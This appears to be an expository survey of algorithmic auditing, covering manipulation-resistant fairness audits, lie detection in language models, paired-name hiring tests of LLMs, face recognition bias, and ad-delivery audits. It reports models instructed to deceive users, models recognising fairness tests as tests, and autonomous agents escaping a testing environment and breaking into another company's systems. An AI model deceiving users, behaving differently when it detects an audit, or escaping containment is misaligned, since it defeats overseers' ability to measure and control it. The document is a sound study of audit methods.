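An auditee that can recognise an auditor's queries can answer them differently from ordinary ones. It can also supply an unrepresentative sample of its records, or change the system once the audit is over. In each case the auditor may do her calculations correctly and still misdescribe the system people use.

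If the auditor has only one channel to the system, such as an interface the company built for the audit, she can't detect manipulation that brings the answers within the fairness threshold. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) concludes that such an audit shows that the interface complies, not that the platform does. A company may need to alter very few answers to hide a gap between groups, which is why *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calls typical black-box fairness audits "highly brittle". The number of answers it must alter rises with the size of the smallest group in the test, so larger and better balanced samples help somewhat.

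Other theorists assume that a company must stand by every answer it has given. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) defines an audit as manipulation-proof if every model that fits the recorded answers has nearly the same fairness gap. Very flexible models make this hard to achieve because they can match the recorded answers and behave quite differently on other queries. According to earlier work cited in *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026), no way of choosing queries for such models beats picking them at random.

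Verma and colleagues calculate how much room for manipulation remains after an audit of a given size. They assume a company that sets every decision the auditor did not check so as to make the gap as wide as possible. Such a company can widen the gap by at least (N − B)/s, where N is the number of decisions that would widen the gap if reversed, B is the number the auditor checked, and s is the size of the larger group. In the example with 1,000 people per group, N is 940, so even if the auditor checked the 500 most useful decisions, the gap could still grow by 0.44. This is a worst case, and few companies would want it. When Verma and colleagues tried ordinary models on three standard datasets, the gap widened by less than the formula gives. Larger audits reduced the room for manipulation but did not eliminate it.

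To detect manipulation, the auditor needs some independent idea of what honest answers would look like (*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025)). She might get it from a second source of data about the platform, even an imperfect one. She also has to keep it private, because a company that knows what she expects can produce answers to match. The protocol in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits* instead aims to prevent the company from tailoring its answers to the test questions.

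Nearly all this theory assumes an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers an audit shared among several parties, one of which secretly works with the platform.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Companies resist giving auditors access to their models, so it would be useful to know whether something else could substitute for that access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this in simulation. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far each could see into the audited model, how many queries it got, and the size of its network, which stood for computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

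In the first task, the auditor estimated the gap in average predictions between two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, and pushed some towards large gaps and others towards small ones. Each estimate used between 4 and 100 queries. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the yes-or-no predictions. The next level revealed the raw score behind each prediction, and further levels revealed the model's three hidden layers one by one, starting with the one nearest the output.

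The second task used 1,500 such classifiers and simulated a dishonest developer, who sometimes reported the model's real response to a query and sometimes its response to a different input. The auditor had to tell which of the two the developer had reported.

The third task used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The auditor had to spot lies in transcripts from an existing benchmark, in which some models were instructed to deceive a user about whether a simple statement was true. The auditor saw the user's question and the reply but not those instructions.

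The table shows the effect of increasing each resource. For the last two tasks, the score is the chance that the auditor rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | More access | More queries or transcripts | A larger auditor's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (average error) | 0.01 to 0.03 lower | 0.04 to 0.10 lower, given a network of at least 10,000 parameters | 0.02 to 0.10 lower |
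| Manipulated answers (score) | Rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little effect beyond the smallest networks |
| Lies (score) | 0.13 higher with the first hidden layer, then 0.01 or less per layer | 0.17 higher without hidden layers, 0.06 higher with them | At most 0.035 higher |

Data and computing power mattered most for the fairness gap. The paper explains that the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor needs only those outputs to estimate it. In the hiring example, an error of 0.10 is larger than the gap itself, which is 0.06, so these improvements could determine whether an audit is useful.

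Access mattered most in audits for manipulation. An auditor that saw only the predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it had. Seeing the raw score helped, as did seeing the hidden layers nearest the input and output, but the middle layer added almost nothing. The average score of 0.69 is modest, though it includes auditors with a single query per model. When the simulated developer cheated, it also reported real hidden layers from the model, but for a different input. The authors think inventing hidden layers would be harder than faking an answer, but they did not test this.

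When detecting lies, an auditor with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92, while one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98. The benefit of the hidden layer varied by model. With only the text of the reply, the score was already 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral.

The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and the most training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The detectors for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance, in a setting where a user stated a harmful purpose and the model deliberately chose a different answer from its usual one. When the auditor could see hidden layers, extra training data slightly reduced the average score on new kinds of lie, perhaps because the detectors had learned the peculiarities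 of the first kind.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and computing power together, for each type of audit. That is sensible, but their figures can't be used to work out how much of one makes up for less of another in a real audit. Their small classifiers took only five numbers as input, and nobody knows whether the same trade-offs apply to a commercial hiring system with hundreds of features and untidy records. For the first two tasks, the researchers also trained each auditor on more than a thousand similar classifiers for which they already knew the right answer. A real auditor usually has only one system and doesn't know the right answer beforehand.

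Some of the benefit of computing power is probably due to the study's design. With 100 queries, the method in the main results gave the auditor's network 5,450 numbers as input, and the smallest networks had only one neuron per layer to process them. An auditor who subtracted one group's average from the other's would not have this problem. The third task is closer to practice because it uses real models, but it covers only one kind of audit and uses benchmark transcripts.

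### Auditing without disclosure

Companies object to deeper access mainly on grounds of secrecy, and researchers have proposed ways around this objection. One is a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, in which a company convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a company could prove that a model's selection rates on a given dataset differ by less than 0.05 while keeping both the model and the dataset secret. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* cites work that replaces an auditor's queries with such proofs.

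Such a proof establishes only the statement in it. It doesn't show that the dataset resembles real applicants, or that the race and sex recorded in it are correct. Unless the company also ties the proof to each live decision, it could prove one model fair and use another. One system that the paper describes lets several parties compute a fairness measure together, with proofs that each encrypted contribution is well formed, but a well-formed contribution can still be false.

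Auditors can also work in a secure environment that the company controls. Casper and colleagues describe a remote interface through which auditors run white-box tests without being able to copy the model. In another version, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and the company runs them on the real one. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open problem, because some combinations of harmless-looking outputs might let someone reconstruct the weights. Auditors can instead inspect the model at the company, under confidentiality agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites.

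On-site access protects secrets, but the company may still decide what the auditor can examine. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only external investigation, according to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. They could not query the main model involved in the break-in, so they lacked even the black-box access that Cen and Alur call the minimum.

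## Controlled tests with matched or labelled inputs

An auditor who can query a system can choose inputs that make its outputs easy to interpret. She might submit two job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name and see whether the scores differ. She might also submit photographs of people she has already identified and count the system's mistakes. Because she controls the inputs, she can rule out explanations that she couldn't rule out with records of real decisions.

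### Matched applicants

The first design comes from campaigns against racial discrimination in the United States. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) reports that in the 1940s and 1950s, civic groups worked with researchers to document discrimination, sometimes by surveying their own communities. The groups needed this evidence because the law did not yet protect civil rights and they had to rely on persuasion.

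In the 1970s the US housing department sponsored large audits that used testers. In a typical test, a black tester and a white tester with similar incomes and backgrounds ask the same letting agent about the same flat. If the agent shows it to only one of them, race is a likely reason. The average difference in treatment over many pairs is the estimate of discrimination.

Real people are hard to match, because one tester may be more charming than the other. Researchers therefore moved towards correspondence studies, such as Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 résumé experiment, in which the applicants exist only on paper. The 50 per cent difference in callbacks in that experiment was only about 3.2 percentage points, as Gao, Jiang and Yan note in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), because employers called back few applicants of either kind. In 2022 the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher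 Walters published a larger study, with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the biggest US companies. Distinctively black names lowered the contact rate in that study by 2.1 percentage points, according to Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026).

Many AI auditors still follow part of this tradition by posing as ordinary users, often with automated accounts. But they can identify who is at fault more easily than social scientists can, because they usually test one identifiable product. A researcher who sends one application to each of a thousand employers learns how much discrimination there is in the market, but not which employers are responsible.

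Vecchione and colleagues regret the loss of community involvement. Tenants and jobseekers once helped design the tests, and the testers could describe in person how an agent had treated them, which moved the public more than statistics did. Most AI auditors had also given up experimental control and instead compared outcomes or error rates between groups of real people, who differ in many ways besides race or sex. As of 2021, Vecchione and colleagues knew of no AI audit that had varied clues to an applicant's sex or race, such as membership of a women's chess club, while holding everything else constant. Language models have since made such tests easy to run, because they accept ordinary text as input, including names.

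### The same test on software

The auditor copies a résumé and changes only the name. She submits each version separately, with the same instructions, and records the two answers. She then repeats this with many résumés, names and vacancies, in case one of them is unusual. She should also submit some versions more than once, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. Most auditors set the model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. This removes most but not all of the variation.

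If the answers are yes or no, only the pairs with different answers carry information about the gap. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white-named version gets a yes, c the number in which only the black-named version does, and n the number of all pairs. The gap in callback rates is (b − c)/n. To check whether it could be chance, the auditor can use McNemar's test, which compares

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

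with 3.84, the cut-off for significance at the 5 per cent level. When Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953, c was 443 and n was 24,024. The gap is 2.12 percentage points and the test statistic is about 186, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Pairing also removes the differences between applicants that add to sampling error when an auditor compares two separate groups.

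Because nothing else differs between the two versions, the auditor can say that the name caused the difference, and an employer can't reply that one group had better qualifications. But the test measures only the effect of the input she changed. A model that marks down anyone with a two-year gap in employment would treat both versions of every résumé alike and pass the test, even if the rule excludes far more women than men.

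### Three audits of language models in hiring

Gao and colleagues followed the design of Kline, Rose and Walters as closely as they could. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of candidates for each. They told 14 language models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as larger than the gap among human employers, which they put at 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation. Keita and colleagues put the gap in the human study at 2.1 points, almost the same as the model's.

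Of the 13 later models, nine favoured black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they trained newer models to behave well. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and their evidence for a change since 2023 comes from a single old model.

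Keita and colleagues got a different result for sex when they asked models about pay. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés and wrote 12 versions of each, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama and Mistral, estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was 0.98 to 2.82 per cent higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. Differences between ethnic groups were less consistent.

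Besides the name, the male versions had "Mr", "he/him" and descriptions such as "decisive", where the female versions had descriptions such as "empathetic". A follow-up on 300 résumés varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male-coded descriptions raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. A good deal of the main result therefore reflects how applicants describe themselves, and an auditor who wanted to know only whether the models penalise women would need the follow-up.

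*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether a pattern from an earlier study of charitable aid occurred elsewhere. In that study, models favoured minority claimants in ratings but penalised some of them in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied only the names. Each model rated applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in groups of four. The study found almost no differences linked to the names.

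None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, black-sounding names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, and the gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

To check that their test could have detected a real gap, the researchers planted disparities in the triage rankings. The test measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. They also collected thousands of extra rankings for hiring, enough to rule out a penalty for black names larger than about a twentieth of a place. They couldn't rule out a penalty of that size in lending or triage.

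The three results are easier to reconcile than they look, because the audits used different models and gave them different tasks. The gap of one percentage point that Gao and colleagues found in several models is also small enough to disappear in an average across five other models. It is reasonable to conclude that recent models no longer favour white names in yes-or-no screening, at least with simple prompts, but not that language models are now fair in hiring.

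### Why the results shift

The prompt can change the result even when the model and the résumés stay the same. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) confirmed that telling models not to discriminate brought measurable bias close to zero in simple tests. They then added realistic details about the employer, such as its name, location and culture. With details about Meta, three leading models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 per cent, despite the same instructions. The gaps favoured black candidates, according to Keita and colleagues. They disappeared when the models explained their reasoning, but returned when the prompt said that the employer was highly selective. Real employers include details like these in their prompts, so an audit with a bare prompt may miss bias that appears in use.

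The order of the candidates can also affect the results. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 of a place, at least as much as any group gained or lost from its names. An auditor who always listed white candidates first would have mistaken this for racial bias. The researchers nearly made a similar error when they reworded the instructions for a subset of the applications and black applicants seemed to lose 0.32 points. The subset had paired black names with weaker applications, and the effect shrank to 0.01 points once they compared similar applications.

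Models can also recognise a test. The models in this audit ranked four identical applications with different names equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it, without prompting, as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. However, they may have ranked the applications equal only because they detected that the applications were the same, since they also tied every set of identical applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When the researchers varied the quality of the applications to disguise the test, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias without prompting only 2 per cent of the time. To get informative rankings, an auditor therefore has to give up perfectly matched sets and balance the differences across many sets.

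A name may suggest class, education or nationality as well as race. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that make decisions, doesn't treat its results for Hispanic names as effects of race, because the names may also suggest that someone is an immigrant. A model may also fail to identify the intended group. Keita and colleagues had four models identify the ethnic group in a sample of their résumés. The models recognised the black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the white versions only 8 per cent of the time, mostly because they answered that the group was unclear. A comparison of "black" and "white" résumés may therefore compare résumés that mention a group with résumés that don't.

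*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different signals of the same identity lead to the same conclusions about bias. The researchers sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, pay and the law. Some requests included a name, some stated the user's race and sex, some used African American dialect, and some followed an earlier conversation with a real person from the group. They measured how much the signal changed the model's answer to each request.

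Three different lists of names gave nearly identical results, but results varied more between different kinds of signal. The changes for black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the kind of signal stayed the same, while the changes for users of the same race had a correlation of about 0.66 across different kinds of signal. In legal advice, GPT-5.2 appeared to favour black users with some signals and white users with others. Although these results did not come from hiring decisions, they give auditors a good reason to use other signals as well as names.

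Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue, in work discussed by Vecchione and colleagues, that race and sex are not separate attributes that a researcher can switch while the rest of a person's life stays the same. Someone's school, neighbourhood and work history may all partly result from race. Their argument means that a gap of zero in a paired test is weak evidence that a system treats black applicants fairly, though it doesn't refute a finding that a name changed a decision.

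An average can also hide changes that affect individuals. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports on nearly one million language-model summaries of 1,073 artificial résumés. When the name on a résumé changed, the facts in the summary stayed mostly the same but the evaluative wording shifted, with no consistent advantage for any group. An audit that compares group averages would pass such a model, even though an applicant whose summary became less enthusiastic because of her name would have grounds to complain.

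None of these audits included a recruiter. Even the studies of human employers mostly stopped at the callback. Vecchione and colleagues point out that in a review of more than 100 such studies, only 13 followed applicants to a job offer, and those found substantial further discrimination after the callback. A manager given a balanced shortlist by a model might still interview only the men. The auditors also did not test a commercial hiring product. They wrote their own prompts for general-purpose models, whereas an employer's software may add its own instructions, filters and scoring.

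### Faces with known answers

In the second design, the auditor runs the software on a test set for which she already knows the right answers and each person's group, then compares error rates across groups. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) used this design to test commercial software that labels faces as male or female.

Buolamwini and Gebru first had to build a test set, because the existing ones contained too few dark-skinned faces. In two widely used collections, about 80 and 86 per cent of the people had lighter skin. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, choosing countries with many women in parliament and with populations at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Three people labelled each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types, and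 a dermatologist made the final decision. The researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". They inferred each politician's sex from names, titles and appearance.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table gives each group's error rate in per cent.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
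|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

(The paper defines these figures as one minus the positive predictive value, which would describe the faces given a particular label. Its totals fit better if they are simply the share of each group that the product got wrong.)

Overall accuracy was between 88 and 94 per cent, so a company that published only that figure could have concealed the problem. Splitting the results only by skin colour or only by sex would still have understated it.

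The African portraits varied more in pose and were often of lower quality, which might have explained the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which had consistent lighting and included people of both skin groups. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8 per cent of darker-skinned women, so photo quality probably doesn't explain the whole gap. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove skin colour caused the errors, because darker skin may go along with facial shapes or hairstyles that were rare in the training data. The labelled test set shows which people the software misclassifies, but a paired test would give stronger evidence of the cause because it changes one feature of a face and keeps the rest the same.

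Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*. The three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 per cent for Microsoft, 4.1 per cent for Face++ and 17.0 per cent for IBM. They also tested two companies that the first audit had not named, and found error rates for the same group of 31.4 per cent for Amazon and 22.5 per cent for Kairos, a smaller firm. The contrast suggests that being named prompted the three companies to improve, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so it is unclear whether they had improved too. The retest also used the same 1,270 faces, so it does not show how well the new versions worked on other people.

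Both audits tested products from 2017 and 2018, so their results are now dated. The products' task was to guess a person's sex, which is different from identifying the person.

### Recent tests of face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs its own tests of face recognition algorithms, which companies submit voluntarily. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) covered 189 algorithms and more than 18 million images. NIST has continued testing since then, using photographs that developers never see, so companies can't tune their software to those images.

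NIST's *FRTE Demographics* measures false matches by having software compare good portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the algorithm wrongly matches about three pairs in 100,000 overall, then calculates the false match rate for each group separately.

The differences are still large. Among the ten best algorithms as of March 2025, the false match rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. It was 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35. The rate at which the software failed to recognise two pictures of the same person varied much less.

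False match rates are more extreme when these traits are combined. *Face Recognition*, a presentation by NIST scientist Grother (2026), shows that one algorithm from 2023 wrongly matched about one pair in 72 among Nigerian women over 65, compared with one in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that training data explains part of the pattern.

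The most extreme ratios may be misleading. NIST reports results for 50 groups, so dividing the worst rate by the best tends to pick out groups whose figures are off by chance. Country of birth is an imperfect substitute for race, and cameras differ between countries. If an official has filed one person's photographs under two names, a correct match between them counts as a false one. The chief scientist of a leading face-recognition company told the Federation that racial differences in practice are closer to a factor of 1.5, but he has an obvious interest in a low figure, and the Federation cites no data for it. But differences in the same direction across many algorithms are hard to explain by data errors alone.

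Overall accuracy has improved a great deal. As of March 2026, the best algorithm missed about one true match in 500 between police mugshots, at a threshold that allows one false match in a million. But those mugshots were good photographs. When the same software compared visa photographs with pictures from a kiosk, it missed about one in 30, and surveillance images are often much worse. NIST has no large labelled collection of surveillance images, so its tests provide the least evidence about the conditions in which a false match is most likely to lead to an arrest.

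The auditor's choice of threshold can also decide the result. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition, and the software matched 28 members to mugshots of other people. Amazon objected that the group had used a confidence threshold of 80 per cent, when the company recommended 99 per cent for police work. The group replied that 80 per cent was the default setting. Vecchione and colleagues argue that audits should test systems as people use them, and on that view the default was a fair choice.

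The number of innocent people a police search will flag depends on the software's false match rates, whose photographs are on file and whom officers search for. Even a perfect measurement of the false match rates is therefore not enough to predict it. Grother gives an example with a database of 100,000 people, 20,000 from one group and 80,000 from another. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair in 100,000 within the first group and one in 10 million within the second, and never matches people across groups. A thousand searches for people who are not on file will produce 20,000 × 1/100,000 × 1,000 = 200 false matches if those people are from the first group, and eight if they are from the second.

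If officers searched for people from the first group twice as often, that group's false matches would double to 400, even though the software had not changed. A human check won't necessarily catch these errors. The Federation of American Scientists warns that the software is often better than people at comparing faces, and that it tends to make mistakes in cases people also find hard.

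## Observing online platforms from the outside

A social media feed is harder to test than face-recognition software, which an auditor can run on photographs she chose herself. What the feed shows depends on each user's history, what other people post and what advertisers are paying that day. Outside auditors also see only what the platform shows its users and customers.

### Five designs

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed adapting social scientists' audit studies to online platforms and described five ways to do it.

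| Design | What the auditor collects | What she can infer | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | The platform's code | What its designers told it to favour | Trade secrecy; behaviour also depends on data |
| Survey of users | Users' answers, or records of their normal use | What different groups see, but not why | Faulty memories; unrepresentative samples |
| Scraping | Replies to automated requests | What the platform shows to anyone who asks | Terms of service; computer-crime law |
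| Sock puppets | What automated fake accounts see | The effect of a trait or habit that she varies | The same rules; the harm of feeding in false data |
| Crowdsourcing | What paid or volunteer testers see | Much the same, with human testers | Cost and recruitment |

In 1984, US regulators made code audits possible for SABRE, an airline reservation system that favoured its owner's flights. They required every such system to tell anyone who asked which criteria it used to order flights and how much weight each carried. Sandvig and colleagues doubt that disclosure would achieve much today. The discussion site Reddit published most of its ranking code but kept one part secret so that spammers couldn't exploit it. Expert programmers still disagreed in public about what part of the published code did.

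Surveys don't disturb the platform, but people have poor memories of what they saw on a screen. Software that saves the pages they visit helps fill the gaps. Scraping works well for public information. For example, a journalist at *The Atlantic* counted 76,897 film genres on Netflix by requesting one web address after another.

Sock puppets and crowdsourcing differ only in whether a program or a person does the testing. Sandvig and colleagues preferred crowdsourcing, largely for legal reasons.

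### Legal exposure

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In 2014 it was unclear whether a website's terms of service, which often forbid automated access, could define authorisation. One of the paper's authors had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal. The paper called it absurd that a researcher might break the law by having a program act as a user, but not by paying a person to act like a program.

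The criminal risk has since fallen. Sandvig and other researchers sued the government, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act. In 2021 the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*. But a company can still sue researchers for breach of contract or close their accounts. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University whose browser extension collected political ads from volunteers.

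Auditors can lower these risks by becoming customers. In the next two audits, researchers registered as ordinary advertisers, paid for their ads and used the statistics that platforms give to any advertiser.

### Who sees an advertisement

Advertisers on Facebook choose an audience, but the platform decides which people in that audience see the ad. When a user's page has room for an ad, Facebook holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. The result depends on the bids and on Facebook's predictions of how the user will respond. A job ad might reach mostly men because the employer asked for men, because other advertisers outbid the employer for women, or because Facebook predicted that men would be more interested.

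In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads to separate these explanations. They gave the ads in each comparison the same audience, or equivalent random ones, which ruled out targeting as the cause. They also ran those ads at the same time and with the same budget, so the ads faced the same competition. Any remaining difference had to come from the ad's content and how Facebook handled it.

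Facebook reported the sex of the people who saw an ad, but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records, which list race, to build an audience of white voters from some regions and black voters from others. They could then infer viewers' race from Facebook's figures on where people saw the ad.

The researchers changed only the budget to measure the effect of competition. The campaigns with the smallest budgets reached an audience that was over 55 per cent men, while those with the largest reached one that was under 45 per cent men. This fits the theory that women cost more to reach, so advertisers with little money lose the auctions for them.

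Content had a larger effect. An ad about bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75 per cent men, while one about cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90 per cent women. The ads' pictures accounted for most of this gap, which appeared from the start of the campaign, before Facebook could have learned much from users' clicks.

To find out whether software was classifying the pictures, the researchers made them about 98 per cent transparent. Users saw a white square, but the file still held the image data. When the ads targeted all adult US users, the audience was about 60 per cent men for the invisible "male" pictures and about 45 per cent for the invisible "female" ones, much like the visible versions. Users could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had very probably classified them.

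The same thing happened with ads for real jobs. The audience for lumber industry job ads was over 90 per cent men and over 70 per cent white, while the audience for janitor job ads was over 65 per cent women and over 75 per cent black. Among the housing ads, the black share of the audience ranged from 51 to 72 per cent. These figures describe the researchers' own ads, so the study can't show how large the skew is for housing or job ads in general.

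### Controlling for qualifications

Facebook could reply that more men than women are qualified to be lumberjacks. US employment law allows some preferences based on genuine job requirements, so this might be a legal defence. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested this explanation with pairs of jobs that require similar qualifications but employ different proportions of women. For example, 98 per cent of drivers delivering for the pizza chain Domino's were men, while more than half of drivers for the grocery service Instacart were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller.

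The researchers ran both ads in a pair at the same time, to the same audience, on Facebook and on LinkedIn. They repeated each comparison with three audiences. If qualifications explained the skew, the two ads should have reached similar shares of women. On Facebook, the shares differed in all nine comparisons, and the ad for the job with the higher proportion of women in its existing workforce always reached the larger share of women.

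On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons was statistically significant, and only barely. Even if the system were fair, nine tests would produce at least one such result about 37 per cent of the time. But the samples were small, and LinkedIn withheld the location data that the researchers needed to infer sex for 31 to 44 per cent of impressions (showings of an ad) in the audience they describe in detail. In that audience, women accounted for 49 per cent of the identifiable impressions for Domino's and 54 per cent for Instacart. With about 900 impressions in all, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The audit therefore found no large skew, but it couldn't rule out a modest one.

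Advertisers may share the blame if they ask Facebook to find people who are likely to apply. When Imana and colleagues instead asked Facebook to show the ad to as many people as possible, the skew shrank but remained significant in at least two of the three audiences for each type of job. Facebook's own choices therefore caused at least some of the skew.

### The settlement with Meta

In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in housing ads. It agreed to build a system that compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it, and adjusts the advertiser's bids to bring the two closer. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain the measure, which the settlement calls variance:

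variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

The sum runs over the groups. A group's eligible share is its share of all the ad impressions that the target audience received in the past 30 days, and its delivered share is its share of impressions for this ad. If men and women each have an eligible share of 0.5, but their delivered shares are 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10 per cent. Among ads with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta must keep variance by sex at or below 10 per cent for 91.7 per cent of ads, and variance by estimated race at or below 10 per cent for 81 per cent of ads.

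An outside reviewer checks compliance. As of 2025 this was Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, with the department's consent. Every four months Meta sends the firm total impressions by group for each ad. Guidehouse recalculates the variance and compares it with the targets. It can't inspect Meta's internal data and runs no test ads, so it has little way to check whether the numbers it receives are correct.

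Even correct numbers might not show how evenly Meta delivers ads. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women have equal shares of its impressions. The targets also count every ad equally, whatever its size. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19 per cent accounted for about 79 per cent of impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The paper doesn't show that Meta has met its targets in either of these ways.

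The researchers then tested Meta's system by running the same ads with and without it. They switched it on by labelling ads for things such as golf and hair products as housing ads. In all 18 pairs, variance by race was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it. The researchers had to estimate the eligible shares from the average delivery of the corrected ads, which makes those ads look somewhat closer to the target than they may have been.

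Across all 36 pairs, including those for sex, the correction also reduced the number of people ads reached by about 10 per cent on average and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by about 12 per cent. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. Guidehouse would not have noticed, because it receives no data on costs.

Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but it was much weaker there than for housing ads, where the settlement required it. Black users received 60 to 65 per cent of the hair-product ad's impressions without the system, 55 to 60 per cent when the researchers labelled it as a job or credit ad, and 43 to 44 per cent when they labelled it as a housing ad.

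### Automated accounts and real users

Researchers often use automated accounts, called sock puppets, to study recommendations. An audit published in 2025 by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 of them on X during the 2024 US presidential election. Right-leaning accounts gained the most from X showing posts to people who didn't follow the author, according to a summary in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025). Because researchers set the sock puppets' preferences, they can see what a platform recommends before a person's own choices influence the results.

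Researchers have to work to make such accounts convincing. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes accounts that connected through home internet addresses to pass as American, and a language model that predicted how each would respond to a video. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts on political videos of one leaning. The researchers then checked whether TikTok recommended more videos of that leaning, retrained the accounts that failed and dropped any that failed again. This check is sensible, but it limits the results to accounts whose recommendations had shifted towards their leaning.

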